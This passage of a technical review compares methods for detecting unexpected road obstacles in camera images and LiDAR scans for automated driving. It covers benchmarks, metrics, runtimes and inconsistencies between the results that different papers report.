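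On RoadAnomaly, the clustering method's AP of 50.0 is well below the 70.9 that Ackermann and Sakaridis report for Maskomaly. The order reverses on ADE-OoD, which is not limited to roads. Nayal, Salloum and colleagues report an AP of 48.8 there for clustering and list 28.2 for Maskomaly and 18.2 for Mask2Anomaly. RbA has a higher AP than clustering, at 66.8, but also a worse FPR95, at 82.4% against 69.4%. Mask transformers that do well in road scenes may therefore do worse in places that look very different from their training images.

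### Computing time

Changing only the score adds little time. Ackermann and Sakaridis measured 0.48 milliseconds for Maskomaly without the border rule on an RTX 4080 GPU. The full version, which they had not optimised, took 182 milliseconds on a CPU. Both figures exclude Mask2Former itself, which accounts for most of the computation.

Mu and colleagues collected times per image for several complete detectors, including LARAD, their own single-network design:

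| Detector | Seconds per image | Images per second | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual pattern learning | 0.217 | 4.6 | RTX A5000 |
| S2M | 0.277 | 3.6 | RTX A5000 |
| RbA | 0.183 | 5.5 | A100 |
| SOTA-RbA, a later method built on RbA | 0.367 | 2.7 | A100 |
| LARAD | 0.073 | 13.8 | RTX 4090 |

Some researchers argue that chains of large models are impractical for a car because each stage adds delay and the car's computer has limited processing power. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 7.7 metres while S2M processes one image and about 2 metres while LARAD does. Slower processing also gives the car fewer chances to confirm a detection before it has to act.

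The table supports part of this argument. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware differs, so LARAD's lead may come partly from a faster graphics card. LARAD also resizes images to 1024 by 1024 pixels, half the size of a Cityscapes image. Comparisons on the same card are more reliable. On the A100, SOTA-RbA takes twice as long as RbA. On the A5000, S2M takes only 28% longer than residual pattern learning, so most of its delay may come from the first detector rather than SAM.

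A car could run the large model only when the first detector flags something. That would save time on empty roads, but obstacles and false alarms would still cause the delay, and engineers have to plan for the slowest case. None of the times in the table were measured on a computer built for vehicles. Mu and colleagues list a version of LARAD for Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles, as future work.

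## Detecting obstacles by their shape with stereo cameras and LiDAR

The camera detectors described so far judge an object by its appearance in a single image, so they can miss a tyre that closely resembles asphalt. Stereo cameras and LiDAR measure distance, which lets software detect that the tyre rises from the road without having a class for tyres. Distance also helps prevent false alarms, because a shadow or a fresh patch of asphalt may look unusual but is flat. *Lost and Found* mentions an earlier camera detector that flagged every image patch unlike the road it had learned, so it also reacted to harmless flat objects.

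Cars measure distance with LiDAR or with stereo cameras, which compare two views of a scene. The stereo detector in *Lost and Found* relies on shape alone. Most LiDAR detectors instead use a network trained to label points with known classes, then look for points that fit none of them, so they share many problems with image methods.

### Telling an upright surface from a flat one

Two cameras mounted side by side record the same point at slightly different horizontal positions. This difference, the disparity, shrinks with distance:

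$$d = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $Z$ the distance to the point. The *Lost and Found* cameras have a focal length of 2300 pixels and sit 21 cm apart, so a point 20 metres away has a disparity of 24.2 pixels.

The detector has to measure how disparity changes from the bottom of the image to the top, because it changes differently on upright surfaces and flat road. Every image row of an upright surface shows a point at about the same distance, so the disparity stays constant. On a flat road, higher rows show asphalt farther away, so the disparity falls.

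Suppose a box 5 cm tall lies 20 metres ahead of cameras mounted 1.3 metres above the road. The box covers about six image rows and has a disparity of 24.2 pixels. Without it, the highest of these rows would show asphalt 20.8 metres away, with a disparity of 23.2 pixels. A stereo method therefore has to detect the box from a shift of at most about 0.9 pixels. At 50 metres, the box covers about two rows and the shift is 0.4 pixels.

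### The detector in *Lost and Found*

The detector uses only grey values and works in eight steps:

1. A standard stereo program estimates the disparity of each pixel. These estimates serve as starting values.
2. The detector takes a small patch around every second pixel.
3. It treats the surface in the patch as a small plane, on which the disparity is $a\bar{y} + b$. Here $\bar{y}$ is the row's position relative to the centre of the patch, $b$ is the disparity at the centre and $a$ is the change from row to row.
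4. It fits $a$ and $b$ twice, once for a road plane that may tilt by up to 25° from flat and once for an obstacle plane that may tilt by up to 45° from upright.
5. For each fit, it shifts the patch by the predicted disparity and adds up the squared brightness differences between the two images. This gives the errors $F_{\text{flat}}$ and $F_{\text{upright}}$.
6. It labels the patch as an obstacle if the upright plane fits clearly better.
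7. It groups nearby obstacle points into clusters. For distant points it searches a wider neighbourhood, because the measurements are noisier, and requires fewer points per cluster.
8. It cuts each cluster into upright boxes of a fixed width, which the paper calls Cluster-Stixels.

Step 6 is a statistical test between two hypotheses:

$$\ln p(\text{images} \mid \text{upright}) - \ln p(\text{images} \mid \text{flat}) > \ln \gamma$$

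Under the paper's model of brightness noise, the left side is proportional to $F_{\text{flat}} - F_{\text{upright}}$. If a patch has errors of 900 for the flat plane and 300 for the upright one, the difference of 600 is strong evidence for an obstacle. If the errors are 320 and 300, both planes fit the images about equally well, and the test labels the patch as road. Raising $\gamma$ reduces false alarms but increases missed obstacles.

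The detector tests each patch separately, so it needs no model of the whole road, which matters on uneven streets. Stixels, an established method used for comparison in the paper, first estimates the shape of the entire road surface and then looks for objects standing on it. On the test streets, which have more complicated road profiles, Stixels raised so many false alarms that its curve lies outside the paper's plot. Another baseline, point compatibility, also works without a road model, but it compares 3D points from a finished disparity map. These points become too noisy at long distances, and in one example point compatibility missed objects that the hypothesis test found.

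On the test set, the detector's boxes covered an average of about 40% of an obstacle's pixels, with an average of three false boxes per frame. The coverage figure counts every obstacle equally, whatever its size. It could come from covering part of every obstacle or from covering some fully and missing the rest, so it doesn't show what share of obstacles the detector found. The paper also states that the detector finds obstacles as low as 5 cm at 20 metres with few false alarms.

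On half-size images, the core computation took about 50 milliseconds on a graphics card, a tenth of the time the previous version needed, but the smallest distant objects were harder to find. At 20 frames per second, three false boxes per frame would mean 60 per second. Several boxes may belong to one false object, and software could discard boxes that don't persist from frame to frame, but a car could not use this output directly to decide when to brake.

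### Objects too flat, too distant or too plain

A plank or a sheet of metal on the road barely changes the disparity. In one of the paper's example scenes, only the hypothesis test detected a tyre lying on the road, and every method missed a square timber because of its low profile. The results also leave out some objects lower than 5 cm.

Distant obstacles are harder to detect because they cover fewer image rows and produce a smaller disparity shift. The detector also makes no decision on patches with too little texture, because a uniformly grey surface matches the other image about equally well at many disparities. It may therefore detect only the edges of a plain painted box.

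Like the benchmark definition of a road obstacle, the geometric test does not account for weight or hardness. *Lost and Found* suggests combining the test with a network that uses appearance, which would help with flat objects of unusual colour and probably with judging weight and hardness.

### How few laser points fall on a small object

LiDAR measures distance directly, so it works on surfaces without texture and in the dark, but its resolution is coarse. The sensor Nekrasov and colleagues used for their STU dataset sends out 128 beams across a vertical angle of 45°. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 0.35° apart, which is 12 cm at 20 metres and 31 cm at 50 metres. One pixel of the *Lost and Found* cameras covers about 0.025°, a fourteenth of that spacing.

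The 5 cm box at 20 metres spans only 0.14° vertically, so at most one LiDAR beam hits it and often none does. If the box returns no points, a detector that relies on LiDAR can't detect it, however good its scoring.

A simple way to detect obstacles by shape with LiDAR is to remove the ground and treat whatever remains as a possible obstacle. Nekrasov and colleagues tried this with Patchwork++, an existing ground-removal program. It worked at short range, but farther away and on roads of varying shape, it raised many false alarms or removed objects along with the ground. They also found its settings hard to adjust to different terrain.

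### The STU dataset

STU pairs the 128-beam LiDAR with eight cameras that cover all directions. Of its 70 sequences with anomalies, 68 are staged. For each staged recording, two lookouts stood at the ends of a quiet road, a third person placed the objects, and a fourth drove at 50 km/h or less. When a lookout reported an approaching vehicle, the team stopped recording and removed the object. The objects include buckets, chairs, ladders, balloons, pillows and yoga mats.

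The validation set has 19 sequences with 1,960 scans. The test set has 51 sequences with 8,022 scans, and Nekrasov and colleagues keep its labels private. Three annotators marked every visible point as normal, anomalous or unlabelled, and checked each other's work.

The labels reach 150 metres, but the evaluation stops at 50 metres because the labels in SemanticKITTI, the main training data, end there. SemanticKITTI is a widely used collection of street scans from a 64-beam LiDAR. The evaluation also skips objects with fewer than five LiDAR points. Both rules keep the test a fair measure of the detectors, but they remove the distant and barely visible objects that matter most when a car is moving fast.

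### Panoptic quality and unknown quality

AP and FPR95 work on LiDAR points as they do on pixels. For whole objects, Nekrasov and colleagues use two measures that count an object as found (TP) if its overlap with a predicted object, measured as IoU, exceeds 50%. FP is the number of false objects and FN the number of missed ones. Panoptic quality (PQ) is

$$\text{PQ} = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{\text{TP}} \text{IoU}}{\text{TP}}}_{\text{segmentation quality}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP} + \frac{1}{2}\text{FP} + \frac{1}{2}\text{FN}}}_{\text{recognition quality}}$$

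Unknown quality (UQ) replaces the second factor with recall, so false objects do not lower it:

$$\text{UQ} = \frac{\sum_{\text{TP}} \text{IoU}}{\text{TP}} \times \frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP} + \text{FN}}$$

Suppose a detector finds 25 of the 100 objects in a test set, with an average IoU of 0.8, and also reports 200 false objects. Its UQ is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%, and its PQ is 0.8 × 25 / (25 + 100 + 37.5) = 12.3%. With 2,000 false objects, UQ would still be 20%, but PQ would fall to 1.9%.

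UQ suits tasks that aim to discover as many unknown objects as possible. Nekrasov and colleagues add PQ because false alarms matter on the road. Segmentation quality, the first factor, can mislead on its own because it covers only the objects that a detector found. The detector with the best segmentation quality on the test set, 86.7%, found 2% of the objects.

### Image methods on point clouds

Nekrasov and colleagues applied five familiar anomaly scores to Mask4Former-3D, a mask transformer for LiDAR. These are the results on the closed test set:

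| Method | AP | FPR95 | Objects found | UQ | PQ | False objects per object found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | 5.17 | 58.1% | 16.8% | 14.2% | 8.8% | 12 |
| Void classifier | 3.92 | 78.6% | 17.6% | 14.9% | 6.9% | 18 |
| Maximum logit | 0.95 | 81.5% | 26.1% | 21.7% | 1.8% | 89 |
| RbA | 0.81 | 100% | 24.0% | 20.0% | 2.7% | 57 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.11 | 82.4% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 57 |

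The last column is calculated from the published recall and recognition quality, assuming that both cover the whole test set at once. The maximum logit found the most objects, a little over a quarter, but produced about 89 false detections for each real object it found.

The AP is low partly because anomalies are so rare. Only a few dozen of the roughly 100,000 points in a scan belong to anomalies, so random scores would reach an AP of about 0.05, and even 5.17 is far above chance. AP is also much lower at long range. The ensemble reached 7.6 within 10 metres and 8.5 between 10 and 20 metres, but only 0.4 between 30 and 40 metres and 0.03 beyond that. Small objects are harder to detect too, with an AP of 2.5 on sequences containing them, compared with 14.4 on sequences with large objects.

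Methods can also miss large objects close to the car, because the networks often labelled them confidently as pedestrians or vehicles. In one example, a network labelled a chair on the road "other vehicle" with a high maximum logit, which indicates confidence. RbA flags regions that the network assigns to no known class, so it can't detect a chair covered by a vehicle mask. This probably explains its FPR95 of 100%.

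Ensembles beat the other scores here on AP, FPR95 and PQ, although they did poorly on images. Nekrasov and colleagues attribute this to disagreement between the networks, since each may be confident in a different wrong label.

The void classifier, which trains on the unlabelled objects in SemanticKITTI as if they were anomalies, also made known objects harder to recognise. On the SemanticKITTI validation scans, PQ fell from 79.6% to 42.9% for people and from 93.5% to 74.4% for cars. An automated car using it would detect a few more buckets but outline many more pedestrians badly.

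As a control, Nekrasov and colleagues ran image detectors on the front camera and scored only the LiDAR points in its view. On the validation set, the image version of RbA reached an AP of 37.1, compared with 1.6 for its LiDAR version. The two scores cover different points, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that appearance provides a lot of evidence that a few laser points lack. The image version still had an FPR95 of 75.2%, partly because parking lots and the backs of traffic signs are unlabelled in Cityscapes but count as normal in SemanticKITTI.

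### Raising pieces of road as stand-in anomalies

Pasting objects from another dataset works badly with LiDAR, because a pasted object has the wrong density of points for its distance and does not hide what lies behind it. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made stand-in anomalies from road points instead. Their method, Point Raise, picks a random road point, takes all points within 25 to 75 cm of it, pulls them towards the sensor and raises each one by a random 25 to 75 cm.

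Laser points on a road form flat rings, so raising them straight up would produce a floating slab. With the chosen setting, the pull shrinks a patch that stretches from 10 to 11 metres to about half its depth, which makes it look more like a compact object. However, every raised point ends up at least 25 cm above the road, so the network gets no examples of low debris.

Li and colleagues also changed the score. A small added branch gives each point one logit for every known class and a second set of equally many outlier logits. The relative energy compares the two sets:

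$$\Delta E = \ln \frac{\sum_{\text{outlier}} e^{z_i}}{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{z_i}}$$

In an invented example with two classes, a road point has known logits of 7 and 3 and outlier logits of 1 and 0, so $\Delta E$ is −5.7. A point on a bucket has known logits of 2 and 1 and outlier logits of 4 and 3, so $\Delta E$ is 2.0. Adding 10 to all the logits changes neither value, so the detector does not depend on their overall level. Training therefore doesn't need the two hand-set energy limits that PEBAL uses.

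On the validation set, Point Raise with this score reached an AP of 10.7 and an FPR95 of 9.6%. Training on unlabelled objects instead gave an AP of 1.5 and an FPR95 of 38.3%.

The same team, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, later made three changes:

- They raised parts of the road according to Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern used in computer graphics to draw natural-looking textures. The heights vary gradually, and the program keeps the largest connected lump.
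- They multiplied the anomaly score by a learned weight of at least 1. The weight depends on how a point's logits compare with learned patterns for each class, which corrects for a network being more confident on common classes, such as road, than on rare ones, such as bicycle.
- They gave unlabelled objects a separate loss with a target score of 0.9, so these objects count as probable anomalies rather than certain ones.

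Their new score, before weighting, is $\ln(1 + e^{\Delta E})$. It always rises with $\Delta E$, so for the same logits it ranks points exactly as the relative energy does. The large gain over the earlier method must therefore come mostly from the other changes. Tests on the validation set, with parts of the method removed, show where:

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled objects only, as full anomalies | 2.1 | 22.5% |
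| Unlabelled objects and raised road, both as full anomalies | 11.0 | 8.3% |
| Without the learned weight | 58.7 | 3.0% |
| Without the separate loss for unlabelled objects | 67.1 | 1.9% |
| Complete method | 74.2 | 1.4% |

Mixing unlabelled objects with the raised road as equals nearly cancels the benefit, probably because the network learns to find the bins, lamps and parking meters that dominate them. The softness of the label hardly matters, since a target of 1.0 in the separate loss still gave an AP of 73.1. (As printed, the paper's main loss would push the scores of normal points up and those of anomalies down. The signs appear to be swapped, because the rest of the method requires the opposite.)

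The complete method barely affected known classes. On STU's normal driving scenes, PQ was 52.4%, compared with 52.7% for the original network.

### LIDO: learning only the known classes

*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) introduces LIDO, a detector that uses no stand-in anomalies. LIDO adds two small output layers to a LiDAR network. One labels the points and pulls each point's feature vector towards a prototype of its class, which is an average over correctly labelled points, weighted by confidence. The other separates the classes further and trains the vectors of known points to have a squared length of at least 5.

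LIDO's anomaly score is the average of two parts:

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1 - \max_c \text{sim}_c\right) \cdot \frac{H}{\log C} \;+\; \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\lVert f' \rVert^2}{5}\right)\right]$$

where $\text{sim}_c$ is the similarity between the point and the prototype of class $c$, $H$ is the entropy of the softmax values, $C$ is the number of classes and $f'$ is the vector from the second layer. Three invented points show how it behaves, ignoring a final rescaling of the first part:

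| Point | Highest similarity | Scaled entropy | Squared length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.95 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 0.001 |
| Bucket | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Chair, confidently labelled as a vehicle | 0.90 | 0.10 | 5.5 | 0.005 |

The method depends on unknown objects producing short vectors that lie far from every prototype. Training does not enforce this, so a chair whose features resemble a vehicle's can still get an anomaly score almost as low as the road's.

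On the validation set, the vector length alone gave an AP of 16.7 and an FPR95 of 100%, and the similarity and entropy alone gave 14.8 and 36.6%. Together they gave 27.5 and 34.9%, which suggests that they miss different anomalies. LIDO took 38 milliseconds per scan on an A40 graphics card, compared with 287 for three networks running in parallel.

Mosco and colleagues also built test sets by inserting 3D models of objects into real scans from three driving datasets, recorded with 32-, 40- and 64-beam sensors. Their program keeps only the points that the sensor's beams would have hit, removes the scan points that the object hides, and calculates how strongly the object's surface would reflect the laser. At least 40% of the scans contain no inserted object, so the sets can also be used to measure false alarms on normal scenes.

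LIDO did not lead on every dataset. With one object per scan on the 32-beam nuScenes data, the ensemble reached an AP of 18.3 and LIDO 6.8. LIDO's average overlap on known classes also dropped there, from 72.8% to 60.6%. On the 40-beam data, LIDO was clearly better than the ensemble, but its AP was only 4.0. Mosco and colleagues suggest that sparse points make the class prototypes less reliable.

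### ReinSeg: adding eight cameras to LIDO

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *ReinSeg*, use STU's eight cameras to correct LIDO's features:

1. They first adapt LIDO to normal driving scans from STU, then freeze it.
2. An image network condenses the eight camera images into 896 feature vectors.
3. The method divides the ground around the car into cells of 25 cm. Each cell that contains laser points collects information from the image vectors that match it best. It doesn't use the measured positions of the cameras.
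4. The result becomes a correction to each point's features, limited to 10% of their length.
5. LIDO's unchanged formula scores the corrected features.

The limit in step 4 is essential because LIDO's prototypes describe particular positions in feature space, and large corrections make them useless. Without the limit, AP on the validation set fell from 35.7 to 18.4, and FPR95 rose from 10.6% to 77.8%.

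Compared with the original LIDO, ReinSeg raised AP by 8.1 points and cut FPR95 by more than two thirds. The controls attribute much of this to causes other than the cameras:

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIDO | 27.5 | 34.9% |
| LIDO adapted to STU scans, no images | 30.0 | 12.9% |
| Same, with a trained correction but no images | 33.0 | 11.6% |
| ReinSeg with images | 35.7 | 10.6% |

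Nearly all of the drop in FPR95 came from adapting LIDO to the new sensor and streets. Using the images raised AP by 2.7 points over a correction trained without them. When Zhang and colleagues supplied images from elsewhere on the same drive, at least 25 metres away, AP fell only to 35.0. This suggests that the images help the detector recognise the type of surroundings more than the object itself. Their coarse resolution also supports this, since each image vector from a camera with a 60° view covers about 1.5 metres of width at a distance of 20 metres, several times the width of a bucket.

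Zhang and colleagues emphasise that ReinSeg stays at least six AP points above the original LIDO even when every camera fails. It then has almost no advantage over the correction trained without images. The result still matters for safety, because camera failure did not make the LiDAR detector worse. ReinSeg took 46 milliseconds per scan on an RTX 4090, fast enough for a sensor that delivers ten scans per second.

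### Validation and test results

The gap between validation and test results is large enough to change how the methods compare. Each cell gives AP and FPR95:

| Detector | Example anomalies in training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | none | 6.9 / 37.3% | 5.2 / 58.1% |
| Relative energy learning | raised road | 10.7 / 9.6% | 10.2 / 21.7% |
| LIDO | none | 27.5 / 34.9% | 15.0 / 34.3% |
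| ReinSeg | artificial feature vectors, only while adapting LIDO | 35.7 / 10.6% | – |
| Neural distribution prior | raised road, unlabelled objects | 74.2 / 1.4% | 61.3 / 3.3% |

ReinSeg has only validation results. Zhang and colleagues do not compare it with the neural distribution prior, which has about twice its AP. They report a lower FPR95 for ReinSeg than for relative energy learning, but they list 11.6% for the latter. The 2025 paper gives 9.6%, which is lower than ReinSeg's FPR95.

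LIDO lost nearly half its AP on the test set, so ReinSeg may lose a similar share. The ensemble's validation results also call for caution, because the main text of the STU paper assigns 19 sequences to the validation set, but its supplement describes an evaluation on three.

The methods also differ in their training data. For STU, Mosco and colleagues trained LIDO only on 64-beam SemanticKITTI scans, while relative energy learning was also trained on a sequence from STU's own vehicle. The effect of adapting LIDO suggests that this difference has a large influence on false alarms.

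Li and colleagues describe the neural distribution prior's test AP as more than ten times the previous best, comparing it with the ensemble's 5.2. It is six times the AP of their own earlier method and four times that of LIDO. These increases are still large, but the neural distribution prior found only 25.6% of the objects in the test set, slightly fewer than the maximum logit and well below the 34.0% found by relative energy learning. Its PQ of 25.0% is much higher than that of either method because it raises only about 1.5 false objects for each object found, compared with 13 for relative energy learning.

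AP can reach 61 with only a quarter of the objects found because large, near objects dominate it, as they do when AP is computed over pixels. The 50% overlap rule also counts many small objects as missed when their outlines are only slightly wrong, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their outlines can be slightly wrong. Such outlines would usually be good enough for braking, so the true share of useful detections is probably higher than 25.6%.

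False alarms remain frequent when the threshold is low enough to catch nearly all anomalous points. An average scan in the validation set has about 98,900 normal points and 45 anomalous ones, based on Zhang and colleagues' point counts. At the threshold for 95% recall, the neural distribution prior would catch 42 of the anomalous points but also flag about 1,400 normal ones per scan. ReinSeg would flag about 10,500 normal points and the original LIDO about 34,500, mostly on the road surface.

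## How well the methods perform and where they still fail

The best camera detectors make few errors on the standard image benchmarks. They catch 95% of the anomalous pixels in RoadAnomaly21 while flagging about 2% of the normal ones, and on RoadObstacle21 they flag less than 0.1% of the normal pixels. Some of the same detectors do much worse in a different country, with a different camera or in different light, or when they must outline each object separately.

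### The best published results by year

The table lists the strongest published results of each year. It includes two detectors for years in which no single detector led on both test sets. Years are publication years, and a dash marks a missing value.

| Year | Detector | RoadAnomaly21 (AP / FPR95) | Component F1 | RoadObstacle21 (AP / FPR95) | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Entropy maximization | 85.5 / 15.0% | 34.5 | 85.1 / 0.8% | 54.2 |
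| 2022 | DenseHybrid | 78.0 / 9.8% | – | 80.8 / 6.0% | – |
| 2023 | Mask2Anomaly | 88.7 / 14.6% | 47.2 | 93.3 / 0.2% | – |
| 2023 | EAM | 93.8 / 4.1% | 60.9 | – | – |
| 2024 | UNO | 96.3 / 2.0% | – | 93.2 / 0.2% | – |
| 2024 | MultiShiftSeg | 91.9 / 4.9% | – | 95.3 / 0.07% | – |
| 2025 | UEM | 95.6 / 4.7% | – | 94.4 / 0.10% | – |
| 2025 | OoDDINO | 85.6 / 7.7% | – | 94.5 / 0.05% | – |
| 2026 | LARAD | 96.6 / 2.5% | – | 90.6 / 0.07% | – |

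The figures from 2024 onwards come from the comparison by Mu and colleagues. UEM adds a module to an existing segmentation network and trains it with stand-in anomalies. DenseHybrid's two results come from versions that were trained differently. The benchmark's public leaderboard accepts new entries at any time, so its current ranking may differ.

On RoadObstacle21, cutting the false positive rate from 0.8% to 0.05% raises precision at 95% recall from about 27% to 85%.

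AP and FPR95 do not show whether the newer detectors find more separate objects, and Mu and colleagues do not list component F1. The best component F1 scores that Laskar and colleagues collected in 2025 were 60.9 on RoadAnomaly21 and 75.0 on RoadObstacle21, well below the best APs they list, which are about 95 on both datasets.

### Different scores for the same detector

Published results for the same detector can differ by more than the gap between first and fifth place. On the 60 images of RoadAnomaly, Mu and colleagues list an AP of 85.4 for RbA, the figure from the original RbA paper, while Nayal, Salloum and colleagues list 90.3. Their figures for OoDDINO differ by eight points. Neither paper explains the differences, and the higher figures may come from later versions or different base networks.

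Maskomaly has three published AP scores on the same images: 70.9 for the complete method, 80.8 for the variant with only the best query, and 73.2 in Yan and Elger's reproduction. Mu and colleagues list the score of 80.8. Yan and Elger mark reproduced scores with an asterisk to distinguish them from copied ones.

These differences affect claims to be the best:

- Mu and colleagues claim the lowest FPR95 on RoadAnomaly for LARAD, at 3.96%. Nayal, Salloum and colleagues list 2.11% for OoDDINO, which would make the claim wrong.
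- Laskar and colleagues give 94.5 as the best AP on RoadAnomaly21, although they tested UNO, which Mu and colleagues list at 96.3. The 94.5 matches the figure that Ackermann and Sakaridis gave for RbA, and the FPR95 next to it belongs to EAM, so the "best" pair does not describe any one detector.
- Nayal, Salloum and colleagues write that their clustering method outperforms PEBAL. Its AP is higher (50.0 against 45.1), but so is its FPR95 (61.6% against 44.6%). They also label PEBAL "training free", although it retrains part of its network on pasted objects.

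A lead of one or two points in a table assembled from several papers is weak evidence that one detector is better. Comparisons are more reliable when one team runs every detector on the same images, even if that team may not find the best settings for each.

### ISSU: the same detectors on Indian streets

In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, Laskar and colleagues introduce ISSU, a dataset built from recordings of Indian roads, which are more cluttered than the streets in Cityscapes. Each pixel is labelled as one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, an anomaly or void, so the test can measure both how well a detector finds unknown objects and how it affects the recognition of cars and people.

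ISSU has 3,436 training images without anomalies, 762 validation images and 980 still test images from the same sources. A further test set has 103 short video clips from a consumer dashcam, with 1,140 labelled frames. Seven annotators labelled the data over two months. They counted objects such as tyres, animals, piles of sand and traffic cones as anomalies only if they were on the road or within 2 metres of it. They marked auto-rickshaws as void because these are common where the images were taken. Deep potholes count as anomalies in ISSU but not in SegmentMeIfYouCan.

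Laskar and colleagues trained each detector once on Indian images and once on Cityscapes. They scored it on everything labelled in the image and again on the road alone. RbA and UNO also trained with stand-in anomalies, and PixOOD did not. Each cell gives AP and FPR95:

| Training images | Test images | Area scored | PixOOD | RbA | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | India, stills | whole image | 20.3 / 39.4% | 79.1 / 3.9% | 71.4 / 3.0% |
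| India | India, dashcam | whole image | 6.2 / 56.5% | 37.7 / 29.4% | 30.4 / 89.7% |
| Cityscapes | India, stills | whole image | 11.4 / 73.7% | 56.4 / 80.8% | 55.5 / 93.0% |
| Cityscapes | India, dashcam | whole image | 4.8 / 80.7% | 24.6 / 91.6% | 37.2 / 92.4% |
| India | India, stills | road only | 93.1 / 4.3% | 95.8 / 1.7% | 94.0 / 1.2% |
| India | India, dashcam | road only | 83.1 / 10.1% | 57.2 / 33.7% | 56.1 / 92.3% |
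| Cityscapes | India, stills | road only | 92.3 / 5.1% | 76.1 / 68.9% | 66.3 / 90.8% |
| Cityscapes | India, dashcam | road only | 84.3 / 10.8% | 37.9 / 87.9% | 49.1 / 90.5% |

Whenever the country or the camera changes, PixOOD performs far worse than other detectors on the whole image but far better on the road. It scores pixels one by one and flags many harmless things beside the road. Laskar and colleagues note that road surfaces look similar in different countries, which helps such pixel-wise detectors when only the road is evaluated. Anomalies make up a larger share of the road than of the whole image, so AP values for the two areas are not directly comparable, but the detectors' rankings are.

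The older test sets show a similar reversal. In the comparison by Mu and colleagues, PixOOD has the highest AP on RoadAnomaly (96.4) but the second lowest on RoadAnomaly21 (68.9). The ranking of methods therefore depends heavily on the choice of test set. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, compare methods on RoadObstacle21 and on Lost and Found without its known classes, which suits their focus on road obstacles but leaves out animals and vehicles beside the road.

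UNO, a benchmark leader, has an FPR95 of 2.0% on RoadAnomaly21 but 93.0% on ISSU's still images after training on Cityscapes. FPR95 doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, so their rarity in ISSU cannot explain the difference. However, the versions of UNO tested on the two datasets may have been trained on different data.

Local training data solves much of this problem for still images. After training on Indian images, UNO has an FPR95 of 3.0% on other Indian images. This figure may be slightly optimistic because Laskar and colleagues split one collection into training and test sets by whether the images contained anomalies, so images from the same drive could be in both. Local training data did not solve the problem for dashcam clips. Laskar and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the dashcam's lower image quality, but the clips also show different scenes.

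### What a detector costs the rest of the system

ISSU also measures how much a detector degrades the labels of known objects. Its open-set overlap is the average overlap on known classes after counting the detector's mistakes as labelling errors. The table shows UNO at two thresholds, one that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels and one that flags 5% of the normal pixels:

| Training → test | Known-class overlap without detector | Overlap at 95% recall | Overlap at 5% false positives | Anomalous pixels caught at 5% false positives |
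|---|---|---|---|---|
| India → stills | 73.7% | 68.4% | 65.9% | 96.9% |
| India → dashcam | 59.0% | 9.8% | 55.2% | 84.8% |
| Cityscapes → stills | 68.1% | 12.0% | 65.6% | 79.1% |
| Cityscapes → dashcam | 57.2% | 6.6% | 54.6% | 70.4% |

In three of the four cases, a threshold set for 95% recall would leave a car nearly unable to recognise roads, cars and people. In those cases, the stricter threshold lowers overlap by only 2.5 to 4 points but misses 15% to 30% of the anomalous pixels. Even then, false alarms cover about 4.5% of each still image, twice the area of the anomalies.

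Detectors with nearly the same component F1 can make different kinds of errors. On ISSU's still images, UNO scores 27.8 after training on Cityscapes and 27.7 after training on Indian images. The Cityscapes version covers less of each object (an average sIoU of 27.8 against 44.3), so a car using it would be more likely to hit an obstacle. It also raises fewer false alarms (an average PPV of 43.3 against 29.1), so the car would be less likely to brake unnecessarily.

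Laskar and colleagues also collected the best value that any detector reached on each test set. The values in a row may belong to different detectors:

| Test set | Area scored | AP | FPR95 | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | road | 95.1 | 0.1% | 75.0 |
| ISSU, stills | road | 95.8 | 1.2% | 41.5 |
| ISSU, dashcam | road | 83.1 | 10.1% | 31.1 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | whole image | 94.5 | 4.1% | 60.9 |
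| ISSU, stills | whole image | 79.2 | 3.0% | 27.7 |
| ISSU, dashcam | whole image | 45.2 | 24.7% | 18.5 |

On the road alone, the best AP on ISSU's still images is slightly higher than on RoadObstacle21, but the best component F1 is little more than half as high. A few ISSU scores look like processing errors. For example, PEBAL has an AP of 64.5 but a component F1 of 0.0 on the still images. A detector that ranks pixels that well should outline at least some objects.

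### OoDIS: one outline per object

In *OoDIS*, Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave every anomalous object in RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and FS Lost and Found its own label. Software that predicts where animals will move has to distinguish a single cow from three that appear as one patch. The change had the largest effect on RoadAnomaly21, where 262 connected components became 739 objects, partly because some images show flocks with dozens of sheep.

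RoadObstacle21 went from 388 components to 557 objects, but part of this increase probably comes from extra images. OoDIS counts 412 images, 85 more than the 327 that Chan and colleagues scored. They had also collected exactly 85 night and bad-weather images, which they left out.

The main measure is object AP, the area under the object-level precision-recall curve obtained by ranking all predictions by confidence. A prediction counts as correct if its overlap with one object (IoU) exceeds a threshold. AP50 uses a threshold of 50%, while the stricter standard version averages over thresholds from 50% to 95%. The benchmark includes objects as small as 10 pixels.

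Nekrasov and colleagues tested three detectors from 2023:

- UGainS takes the anomaly map of a fine-tuned RbA, picks well-spaced points in its high-scoring areas and prompts SAM to outline an object at each point.
- Mask2Anomaly treats each connected patch of high scores as an object and discards patches that overlap confidently recognised classes.
- U3HS uses no stand-in anomalies and groups uncertain pixels by learned features. Its code was not public, so Nekrasov and colleagues rebuilt it with help from its developers.

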